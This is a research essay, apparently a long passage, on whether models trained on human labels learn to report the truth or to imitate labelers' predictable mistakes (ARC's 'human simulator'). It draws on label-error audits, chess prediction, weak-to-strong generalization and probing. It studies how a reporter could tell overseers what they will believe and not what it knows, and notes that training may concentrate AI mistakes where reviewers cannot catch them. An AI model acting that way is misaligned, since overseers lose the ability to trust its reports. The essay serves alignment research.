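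This makes break-even figures like 860 too pessimistic if people's mistakes follow a few patterns. Such figures mark where the simulator beats a reporter that is always truthful, but a reporter that is truthful with some exceptions may have beaten both long before then. The figures are also too pessimistic if some of the mistakes are careless, because a simulator that reasons flawlessly needs rules for those mistakes, just as the truthful reporter does.

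The length of each rule matters as much as the number of rules. A reporter that has to describe glass under a lamp in terms of individual atoms might need far more than 200 bits for that rule. At 2,000 bits per rule, the five rules in the first case take 10,000 bits, the same as the simulator.

### Why more labels don't help

The simulator's total advantage grows in proportion to the number of labels collected by the same process. If 1% of labels are wrong and every mistake is predictable, the simulator gains 8,080 bits from 100,000 labels and 80,800 from a million. Its description stays the same length as labels are added, so if it starts out 10,000 bits longer than the truthful reporter's, the simulator overtakes the truthful reporter at about 124,000 labels. This is the arithmetic behind Christiano's earlier warning that a steady supply of predictable mistakes eventually outweighs a fixed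 inductive bias.

More labels can also change whether the simulator or the reporter with exceptions does better. If the trainers in the middle row of the table collect ten million labels instead of one million, each rare kind of mistake occurs 100 times, which is enough to justify a rule. The reporter with exceptions then needs all 55 rules, which take 11,000 bits, and the simulator has the shorter message. If people make only five kinds of mistake, the reporter with exceptions still needs 1,000 bits, however many labels the trainers collect. So a larger dataset always counts against the reporter that is truthful everywhere, but it favors full simulation only if people make enough different kinds of mistake.

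Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, leads to a similar conclusion without assuming a fixed description length. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which starts with some belief in each parameter setting and shifts belief toward the settings that fit the data. Its central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the average probability that the model gives the data, with each parameter setting weighted by the initial belief in it. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the free energy also equals the expected training loss plus the distance between the final and initial beliefs. These two terms resemble the two parts of the message above.

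For a region of parameter space around one solution, and leaving out smaller terms, the formula is:

free energy ≈ n × (average loss) + λ × log n

Here n is the number of labels, the logarithms are natural, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity. In a classical model, λ is half the number of parameters. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains why it can be lower in a neural network, where many different parameter settings compute the same function. One of his examples has two parameters, a and b, and a loss of a²b². The fit is perfect wherever either parameter is zero, which lowers λ from 1 to 1/2. The penalty for complexity grows with log n because more data require more precision.

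Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the formula to compare a simpler solution that fits worse with a more complex one that fits better. Bayesian learning prefers the simpler solution as long as:

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in average loss)

Suppose the truthful reporter is the simpler solution, the simulator fits the labels better, and their learning coefficients differ by 500. At a million labels, the difference in complexity is about 9,970 bits, close to the 10,000 assumed above. A fully predictable 1% error rate gives the simulator a loss advantage of 0.081 bits per label, or 0.056 in natural units. The preference switches to the simulator at about 103,000 labels. At an error rate of 0.1%, it switches at about 864,000. Any positive loss advantage eventually outweighs the difference in complexity, because n grows faster than log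 n.

In an example from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the simpler solution is misaligned, but with enough data we "get what we asked for." Similarly, *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that a simple program that is slightly wrong may dominate until the dataset is large. When the labels are mistaken, the simpler solution is instead the truthful one. The labels record what people would say, so a model that reports the truth is slightly wrong by their standard, and a small dataset protects it from losing to a model that predicts the labeler.

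If the labels are perfect, the loss difference is zero and only the λ term remains. That term grows with log n, so adding more of these labels strengthens the preference for the simpler reporter.

There are two reasons not to take these thresholds as predictions. First, the comparison requires each solution to be at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change in the parameters reduces the loss. A truthful reporter may not be at one. As the lamp clips showed, nearly all of its remaining gradient comes from the mistaken labels. If a small change can begin to add an exception, training will start to move away from full truthfulness immediately, even with fewer than 103,000 labels.

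The second is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas networks train by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment in which gradient descent approached a simpler solution first and then settled on a more complex one that fit better, much as Bayesian learning would with more and more data. Levine still lists the connection between the two kinds of learning as an open problem. Another of his open problems resembles the choice between the reporters. A small network learns to play a game in which the coin is at the right-hand end in all but a fraction ε of training episodes, so "move right" and "go to the coin" fit equally well except in those episodes. The problem is to find how likely the network is to learn "move right" for each value of ε. For linear models, the answer depends on how the input is encoded. For networks of finite width, Levine describes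 the question as open at every value of ε, including zero, even when the network is only two units wide. If nobody can calculate the threshold even for a two-unit network playing this game, the figures for the SmartVault can only be a guide to how the threshold depends on the number of labels, the error rate and the difference in complexity.

### ARC's margin of error

Christiano and colleagues use "margin of error" to mean the amount of systematic label error that a training method biased toward the truthful reporter can tolerate. They don't calculate this margin, and they think it is hard to judge whether label errors will be an obstacle before knowing how large it can be.

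Christiano and colleagues give two figures for the error rate that trainers can tolerate. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the truthful reporter, they say any rate significantly below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. If training takes a billion labels without a single error, the rate has to be about 1 in a billion. They consider even that potentially achievable with realistic levels of care and paranoia, though applying so much care to every label might cost too much. They also doubt that 10,000 labels will be enough, because the hardest cases are those where the truthful reporter is complex relative to the predictor, and a complex reporter may need a lot of data.

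Both figures follow the same rule: the trainers should expect fewer than one error in the whole dataset. That is a very cautious standard. By the formula above, one predictable error is worth about 15 bits to the simulator in a dataset of 10,000 labels, and about 31 bits in a dataset of a billion. A method that preferred the truthful reporter by more than 31 bits would therefore survive one error in a billion. If it preferred the truthful reporter by 10,000 bits, it could tolerate about 440 errors in the billion, and in a dataset of 10,000 yes/no labels no number of errors could outweigh the preference. In general:

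margin of error, in mistakes ≈ (preference for the truthful reporter, in bits) ÷ (log2(N/k) + 1.44)

There is a margin only if the preference is for the truthful reporter, and it is generous if that preference is large. Christiano and colleagues fear that the preference may instead be for the simulator, which could already be the simpler of the two. Sharing parameters makes this more likely, because they consider it almost inevitable that a reporter trained together with the predictor will reuse the predictor's model of people. If reuse cut the simulator's extra description from 10,000 bits to 500, about 30 predictable errors in a million labels would be enough to favor it.

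Their argument doesn't depend on reuse, because a simulator that models people from scratch might still be simpler than a translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the same possibility to reject a proposal that rewards reporters for giving more varied answers. A simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, it is still simpler with this randomness added.

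In such a case the preference in the formula is negative, so the simulator has the advantage even when the labels are perfect. Predictable mistakes increase that advantage.

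## How often are human labels wrong, and can the mistakes be predicted?

The human simulator's advantage depends on how many labels are wrong and how well the reporter can tell which ones. Researchers have measured error rates for many datasets, but they have measured how predictable the errors are much less often. We therefore calculated some of the estimates of predictability here from published results.

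### Error rates in common datasets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten datasets that researchers use to compare models. Software first flagged labels that looked unlikely given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged item (or a sample, in the two largest datasets), and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels failed this test. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches. The true rates could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the software hadn't flagged.

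Some of these errors are not mistakes about a clear fact. Sometimes the workers couldn't agree on any label, or agreed that two labels applied or that neither did. The last column below counts only the cases where most workers chose the same replacement.

| Dataset | Labels | Errors | Errors with an agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 15 (0.15%) | 10 (0.10%) |
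| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 10,000 | 54 (0.54%) | 18 (0.18%) |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 25,000 | 725 (2.9%) | 173 (0.7%) |
| ImageNet (photos) | 50,000 | 2,916 (5.8%) | 1,428 (2.9%) |

The audit also relied on human labels, some of them poor. When Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tried the same checking procedure in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, they found that some workers spent unreasonably little time on the text and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. They added safeguards and rechecked the flagged items from two of the datasets. The number of errors fell from 725 to 541 among the film reviews, and from 732 to 510 in a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews.

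### Expert-made material

Errors may not be much rarer when experts write the questions or check each other's work. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. Its publisher, the research organization Epoch AI, had each problem peer-reviewed, but a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, also from Epoch AI, gives an original estimate of 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and faults in the answer key or the checking script.

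In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 12 update fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That is six times the original estimate of the share of problems with errors, though the update may also have fixed minor faults that the estimate didn't count.

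Coding tests have similar problems. SWE-bench Pro asks AI models to add features to existing software, then runs automated tests on the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 to be broken (27.4%), while experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). A forum user who audited the whole set reported in a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that they considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

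These audits count faulty problems and tests, not all of which come from mistaken beliefs. A SWE-bench Pro test may reject working code because the test requires a class name that the instructions never mention. The programmers who wrote that test were checking one particular change and may not have believed anything false about the code. A wrong FrontierMath answer is more likely than either that test or an ambiguous math question to reflect a mistaken belief.

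A model trained on the results of faulty tests scores better by predicting whether code will pass than by judging whether it works. To do this, the model has to learn how the tests behave, but it doesn't need to model human perception.

### The gap to one in a billion

Even the digits, the cleanest of the ten datasets, have 10 clear mistakes in 10,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a training set of 10,000 labels, and 1 in a billion for a training set of a billion. The error rate in the digits is ten times the first limit and a million times the second.

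The comparison is unfair to ARC's proposal in one respect, because the people who labeled these datasets generally had to label whatever they received, whereas ARC would use only questions that its labelers can answer with confidence. Dropping the doubtful cases would remove many of the errors above, such as those on film reviews that five readers can't agree on. It wouldn't remove confident mistakes, like calling glass a diamond under the misleading lamp. None of these audits measured the error rate among labels that people were sure of.

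It would also be hard to show that a dataset met the stricter standard. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in a billion, auditors would have to check about 3 billion randomly chosen labels and find no errors. Their checks would have to be more reliable than the labels, but the two audits of film reviews disagreed about far more than one item in a billion.

Such a strict standard would be unnecessary if the preference for the truthful reporter were strong enough. But at the digits' rate of clear mistakes, a million labels would contain 1,000 of them. In the earlier example, about 860 predictable mistakes outweighed a 10,000-bit preference, so the outcome would depend on what share of the 1,000 a reporter can predict.

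### What predicts a mistake?

In their software, Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the correct label. For instance, labelers are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. A truthful reporter can allow for this kind of error by adjusting its confidence in each answer, so these errors give the simulator little advantage. The simulator gains more if mistakes depend on details of the item, such as the angle of the photo.

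Chong and colleagues provide evidence that human labeling mistakes are predictable. They used 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts had marked the part of speech of every word. Crowd workers had later marked the same words, and their majority vote differed from the experts' label on 20.46% of them. Chong and colleagues trained language models on several versions of the data, with wrong labels that came either from these disagreements between crowd workers and experts or from artificial procedures, such as changing labels at random. The model gave the random mistakes very low probabilities, which made them stand out. The human mistakes were much harder to distinguish from correct labels, which suggests that the model had learned which mistakes people tend to make.

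Their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the crowd's mistakes were predictable. One model, trained on the crowd's majority labels, matched 89.3% of the crowd's labels in the test set and 82.0% of the experts'. If the crowd was wrong on 20.46% of the test set, as in the data as a whole, a tagger that always agreed with the experts would match only 79.5% of the crowd's labels. To reach 89.3%, the model must have reproduced the crowd's mistakes on at least 9.8% of the words, which is 48% of all the crowd's mistakes. Given its agreement with the experts, it can have reproduced at most 68% of them.

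The same arithmetic gives a very different result for a version of the data in which 5% of the labels were wrong and the mistakes came from individual dissenting workers. The model matched 89.3% of the labels in that version and 92.8% of the corrected labels, so it reproduced at most 15% of the mistakes. A majority's mistake is likely to recur whenever a similar word appears, while one worker's mistake is outnumbered by correct labels from everyone else. Both estimates count only the model's single best guess for each label, so they leave out the bits a model gains by recognizing that a label is doubtful.

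Part-of-speech tagging follows conventions that experts know but crowd workers may not, so many of the crowd's mistakes probably come from missing knowledge. Mistakes of this kind favor the human simulator.

### Ambiguous items, individual habits and unstable judgment

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate labeling errors that arise because an item is hard for everyone, because an annotator has stable habits, or because the same person judges an item differently on another day. They tested this division on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had each decided whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

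When an error meant a departure from the consensus label, the error rate varied most across items. Its standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across the two rounds. Simple features of the text, such as sentence length or the number of shared words, predicted almost none of the errors, but ambiguity raised the odds of an error ninefold.

That ninefold figure calls for caution because Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the pattern of labels, whereas a reporter would have to recognize ambiguity from the sentences alone. Their fitted model implies that a typical annotator would be wrong on about 6% of the clear items and 35% of the ambiguous ones. Both rates are below one half, so a model that could recognize the ambiguous items and predicted the labels would improve its log loss but not its accuracy. If two items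 in five were ambiguous, knowing which ones would remove about a sixth of the uncertainty about whether a label is wrong.

The pattern reverses when an error is defined as a label that the annotator later rejects. The standard deviation is then 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across items. A reporter that knows who wrote each label could therefore predict this kind of error much better than one that sees only the sentences. These figures come from four annotators and one task, so they may not carry over to other labeling work.

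Annotators were also *less* likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, where others disagreed with them most. Ambiguity multiplied the odds of rejection by 0.68. This makes it harder to remove errors by asking labelers which of their answers they doubt.

### Judging an answer from an AI system

In ARC's training setup, the labeler scores the reporter's answer and so sees it before judging it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people judging an AI system's answers in a similar position. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then saw the answer from an early version of GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the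 time, but not all of the time." After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants' final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, after an hour of checking three questions, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Their confidence in its answers rose during the research even when the answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right. Several participants said they trusted the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it.

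People who defer in this way are wrong where the AI is wrong, so a short rule describes their errors. Recchia and colleagues suspect a similar rule in an earlier experiment that had seemed to show people and AI working well together. Its participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest. But these results don't show how well such a rule predicts individual answers, since two groups with the same average accuracy can fail on different questions. The best evidence of predictability is that the estimates varied much more between questions (a standard deviation of 0.85) than between participants (0.29).

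Whether deference favors the human simulator depends on what labelers defer to. If they tend to accept whatever the reporter tells them, they will also accept a true answer that they would not have reached themselves, which helps the truthful reporter. The simulator benefits when labelers defer to something else, such as another AI system's assurance that the vault is secure, because it can predict that they will believe the assurance and can then repeat it to them.

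Recchia and colleagues caution that experts, or people using better checking methods, might not show the same bias. Their study also used questions that GPT-4 had gotten wrong by accident. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training pressure will concentrate AI mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, people judging such a system would err more often than the participants in Recchia's study did.

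### Predicting human moves in chess

Chess offers far more data on human error. Websites have recorded billions of moves along with each player's rating, and computer programs called engines play well enough to identify the bad moves. Using games from the site Lichess, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) compares two ways to predict what a person will play, either by asking an engine for the best move or by training a model on human games.

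For the first approach, they used Stockfish, a leading engine, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. For the second, they built Maia, which uses Leela's type of neural network but learns to predict human moves. They trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games by players in a narrow range of ratings. The test excluded opening moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

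Maia predicted human chess moves much more accurately than the engines Stockfish and Leela did, and Leela was the better of the two. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on, so it had learned habits specific to that level. Leela's accuracy hardly changed with the players' skill.

Among versions of the chess engine Stockfish that were limited in how many moves ahead they could search, the strongest best predicted the moves of nearly all players, even relatively weak ones. A good move was a better guess at what a weak player would do than a move from a weakened engine. Similarly, a crude model of human limitations could fit labels worse than the truth does, so a human simulator has an advantage only if it models people's actual mistakes.

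Newer models predict moves better still. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested several on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
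| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

The smallest Maia-3 comes within two percentage points of the largest with a sixteenth of the parameters, so predicting people this well, at least in chess, doesn't take a very large model. Allie and Maia-3 also use the earlier moves in the game, which Maia-2 does not. That may help, since previous moves can reveal a player's plan, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell how much.

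*Maia-2* (2024) puts the highest possible accuracy far below 100%, because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. Some of the remaining 43% is therefore random error in the sense used here, which no amount of training would make predictable.

Match rates include good moves as well as bad ones, so they don't isolate mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, meaning a large mistake. It significantly outperformed the simpler methods they compared it with. They also predicted, for positions that hundreds of people had faced, whether a significant fraction of those people would blunder, and their network again did best. This second task comes close to estimating e(X), the chance of a mistake given all the information available to the model.

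The comparison with labeling is loose, because chess players choose moves and do not label facts. A position may have several good moves, so a player who departs from the engine's choice hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Much of Maia's lead may come from predicting style, which plays no part in answering a yes/no question about a diamond. Players must also move in every position, however confusing, while ARC's labelers could skip a scene they didn't understand. And an engine that always plays the best move often fails to match human moves, whereas a truthful reporter would match nearly all the labels in a carefully made dataset. The human simulator would therefore have much less room to improve on the truthful reporter than Maia had to improve on Stockfish.

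## Do trained models copy predictable mistakes?

A model that predicts its labelers' mistakes can reach a lower loss than one that reports the truth. The Maia chess networks show that networks can learn a lot about how people err, but they learned this because their designers trained them to predict human moves. A network whose trainers want the truth might not end up copying the mistakes in its labels, even if copying would lower its loss. Trainers stop gradient descent after a limited number of steps, so the network may never reach the lowest possible loss.

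Researchers can test this only on a task where they know both the truth and how the labels differ from it. Most of the experiments below therefore replace the human labeler with a source of mistakes that the researchers control, such as a weaker model, random chance or an invented rule.

### A weak model as the labeler

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model, the weak supervisor, as the labeler. It learned a task and then labeled new examples. They trained a larger model, the strong student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the student on correct labels to see how well it could do the task. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took many orders of magnitude more computing power to train than the smallest.

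A student that learned only to predict its supervisor would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. The main measure in the experiment is how far the student gets beyond that:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

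Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. In predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

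So the students didn't copy every mistake. They did copy some, as Burns and colleagues found by counting how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right too. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than that, frequently by a noticeable margin, so the two must have shared mistakes. When a question has only two possible answers, simple algebra gives the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats:

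share copied = (agreement − student's accuracy + supervisor's error rate) ÷ (2 × supervisor's error rate)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 75%, and they agree on 85%. The student then repeats two thirds of the supervisor's mistakes, even though it is more accurate overall.

Copying increased with training time. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had finished one pass through the training data. Because it had seen each example at most once, it must have been learning patterns in the mistakes that carried over to new questions, not memorizing individual labels. Singular learning theory would lead us to expect this order, with a simpler solution early on and a better-fitting one after more data.

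On the language datasets, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But trainers need correct labels to identify that peak. If they stop when the student best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out questions, they recover only about 5 of those 15 points.

More surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity and were trained without early stopping. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected the opposite, since a more capable system should predict the labeler better. Burns and colleagues point to earlier studies in which networks had trouble fitting one another's predictions even with enough capacity. A small language model's mistakes come from its own limitations, and a larger model may have learned nothing that helps predict them.

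A large language model, however, has learned a lot about people, because people wrote most of its training text. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, so copying could be a bigger problem with human labelers than it was in their experiment. We may therefore learn little about the SmartVault from the trend with size.

They also worried that the students might have already seen the right answers in the human-written text they learned from before the experiment. To check this, they ran a version with photos from the ImageNet collection, labeled by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were networks that had learned from images without labels. The researchers froze these networks and trained only a new output layer on AlexNet's labels. ARC's reporter is also a new output head on an existing model.

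| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Student's accuracy with correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The students were again more accurate than their supervisor, even though they had seen no labels before AlexNet's. The stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap but was the more accurate of the two.

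### Making the mistakes easier to predict

The supervisors in the main experiment made mistakes that happened to be hard for the students to learn. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied that difficulty directly. They recorded the internal activity of a medium-sized model as it read science questions, producing a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisor could use only the first part of each list. The student had the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisor learned from 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000.

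They compared three sets of labels:

| Labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own answers, which the student could reproduce | Little or no improvement on the supervisor |
| Correct answers, with as many flipped at random as the supervisor got wrong | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A supervisor's own answers, with some flipped at random | About as accurate as that supervisor |

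In the third result, a single dataset contained both types of error. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as we would expect from the comparison of losses.

Students are robust to random errors for the same reason as in the lamp example. As long as random flips affect only a minority of labels, the truth remains the best prediction of the label, and a student with enough data will learn it. The flips slow learning because the student has to average them out, but they don't pull it toward any particular wrong answer. Random errors also don't stop a student from eventually learning the systematic ones. When Burns and colleagues added random flips to the weak labels in their main experiment, students were slower to match the labels, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

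They then tried several rules for choosing which correct labels to flip, keeping the error rate the same. One rule flipped the labels of the longest prompts and another those of the shortest. Two more used a strong model trained on correct labels. One of these flipped the labels the model was least sure of, and the other flipped those it most confidently got right. The students' accuracy varied widely from rule to rule. Students learned the mistakes on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. With random flips, true accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

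Like the lamp in the SmartVault, the rule about long prompts covers many examples, is simple for a network to represent, and depends on a fact that is easy to find in the input. A dataset's error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm the errors will do.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence that stated the supervisor's label and asked the student for its own. The student only had to repeat the supervisor's label to predict it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 (± 0.003), so the students copied nearly all of the supervisor's labels.

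The task is harder for a human simulator, because it has to work out the labeler's verdict for itself. The two experiments are at opposite ends of a range. The student copies some of its supervisor's mistakes when it can barely predict them, and all of them when it can predict them easily. As models get better at predicting people, training on human labels should move toward the second case.

### Which errors can a student inherit?

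Theoretical work since 2023 has tried to explain why students ever improve on their teachers. One line of it concerns the misfit, meaning the amount by which a student's predictions differ from the labels it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the central inequality as:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Here ε is a residual term that depends on the setting. If the teacher's error is 0.10, the misfit is 0.04 and ε is 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.07. Disagreeing with the teacher doesn't by itself guarantee improvement. If a student departs from its teacher at random, its misfit is large, but ε is at least as large, so the bound is no lower than the teacher's error. A student that reproduces the teacher's labels perfectly, as an ideal human simulator does, has a misfit of zero, so the inequality doesn't guarantee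 any improvement in that case either.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show exactly which errors survive in a simple case. Their student fits a weighted sum of fixed features, it measures error by squaring the difference from the truth, and it has unlimited data. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can express, whose average square is E_in, and a part they can't, whose average square is E_out. Let A be the error the student would have even with perfect labels. Then:

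supervisor's error = E_in + E_out

student's error = E_in + A

improvement = E_out − A

The student inherits all of E_in, the part of the supervisors' error that its features can express, and none of E_out, the part they can't. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. The groups differ only in whether the student's features can express the largest part of their error.

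The science-question experiment fits this account. A supervisor that used some of the student's features made mistakes that the student could express, so E_out was close to zero and the student had almost no room to improve on the supervisor. The random flips followed no pattern that any combination of features could express, and the student filtered them out.

The equations also support Christiano's remark about the hidden chair, that a wrong label does harm only if the model can identify what is wrong with it. If a student could express any function of its input, A would be zero, and E_out would also be zero for any mistake that the input predicts, so the student would copy such mistakes in full. Burns and colleagues likewise say that their own method should lead to perfect imitation if the training data are unlimited.

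Real students train with limited data and other constraints. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier explanations attribute to the student: more capacity than the teacher, stronger regularization, or stopping training before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. The last two depend on keeping the student from fitting its labels too closely, so they offer less protection when the mistakes are among the first things the student learns, as with the long prompts.

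Most of this theory describes much simpler models than the ones it is meant to explain. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that several of the main results cover only linear models and assume particular differences between the two models' features. Li and Cai's equations have the same restriction, and they don't cover networks whose features change during training.

Practical work on language models is less encouraging than the figures from 2023. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to improve a strong model with help from weaker ones. It starts from the premise that imitating a weak model directly works poorly because it holds the strong model to a lower level of ability and damages general skills it already had. The method instead isolates the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies that difference to the strong model.

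A student's disagreement with its labelers also doesn't show whether the student is good. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are all identical, and only the truth differs. The student's error is higher than its supervisor's by 1 in one world and lower by 3 in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can show which world we are in, so some correct labels are necessary. Similarly, if a reporter contradicts a labeler about a scene that nobody can check, the SmartVault's owner can't tell which of them is right.

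### Outplaying the players it learned from

A student can also become more accurate than its labelers while only predicting them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to continue records of human games from Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, and others with limits of 1300 and 1500. The networks were given no information about which moves were good, apart from the results of the games. They also had to work out the board position from the list of moves.

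Such a network predicts how likely people are to play each possible next move. A setting called temperature controls how the network chooses a move from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with its predicted probability, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

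Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 6% choose each of ten worse moves. A network that samples from this distribution finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most likely move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players, although a plurality is enough. They also prove that, in their idealized setting and without the low temperature, an exact imitator can never do better than the best player it imitates.

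The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, the network at low temperature falls into the trap every time and plays that position worse than the average player. Similarly, in the formula for the advantage in accuracy, the simulator gains only on questions that labelers get wrong more often than right.

The network trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players' choices were less varied, and they found some support for this in common positions, where moves varied most in the games of the weakest players and least in the set that went up to 1500. But they could measure this only where at least 100 players had faced the same position, which excludes most of the middle of the game. They interpret the results to mean that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500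 who makes random slips, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players make fewer careless mistakes that can be averaged away, and more of their remaining mistakes may come from shared gaps in knowledge.

The improvement was also concentrated in a few positions. Across 100 games, playing at low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to removing errors, and say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

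In weak-to-strong experiments, a student may beat its supervisor by learning to predict the supervisor's labels without the random errors, while still copying the shared misconceptions. Beating the supervisor therefore doesn't show that the student reports what it knows. ARC's simulator with better inference, for example, would outperform every labeler on ordinary scenes but still call the diamond safe after the transistor theft.

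### A wrong answer with the truth still inside

A model that has learned to output a wrong answer may still represent the right one internally, in which case someone could try to extract it. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small, simple models that learn to predict some fact, such as whether a statement is true, from a larger model's internal activity. If a probe can do this with a weighted sum of the activity, the fact is linearly represented.

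Burns and colleagues used probes to find out what training on wrong labels does to a student's internal activity. They averaged the results over several language datasets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels, student left as it was | 72% |
| Student trained on the weak supervisor's labels, then a probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 82% |

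Training on partly wrong labels made the truth easier to read from the student's internal activity. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's answers, so some of the truth was present inside the student but missing from its output. The paper relates this to earlier work on biased training data, in which models gave very biased answers while representing the intended concepts well.

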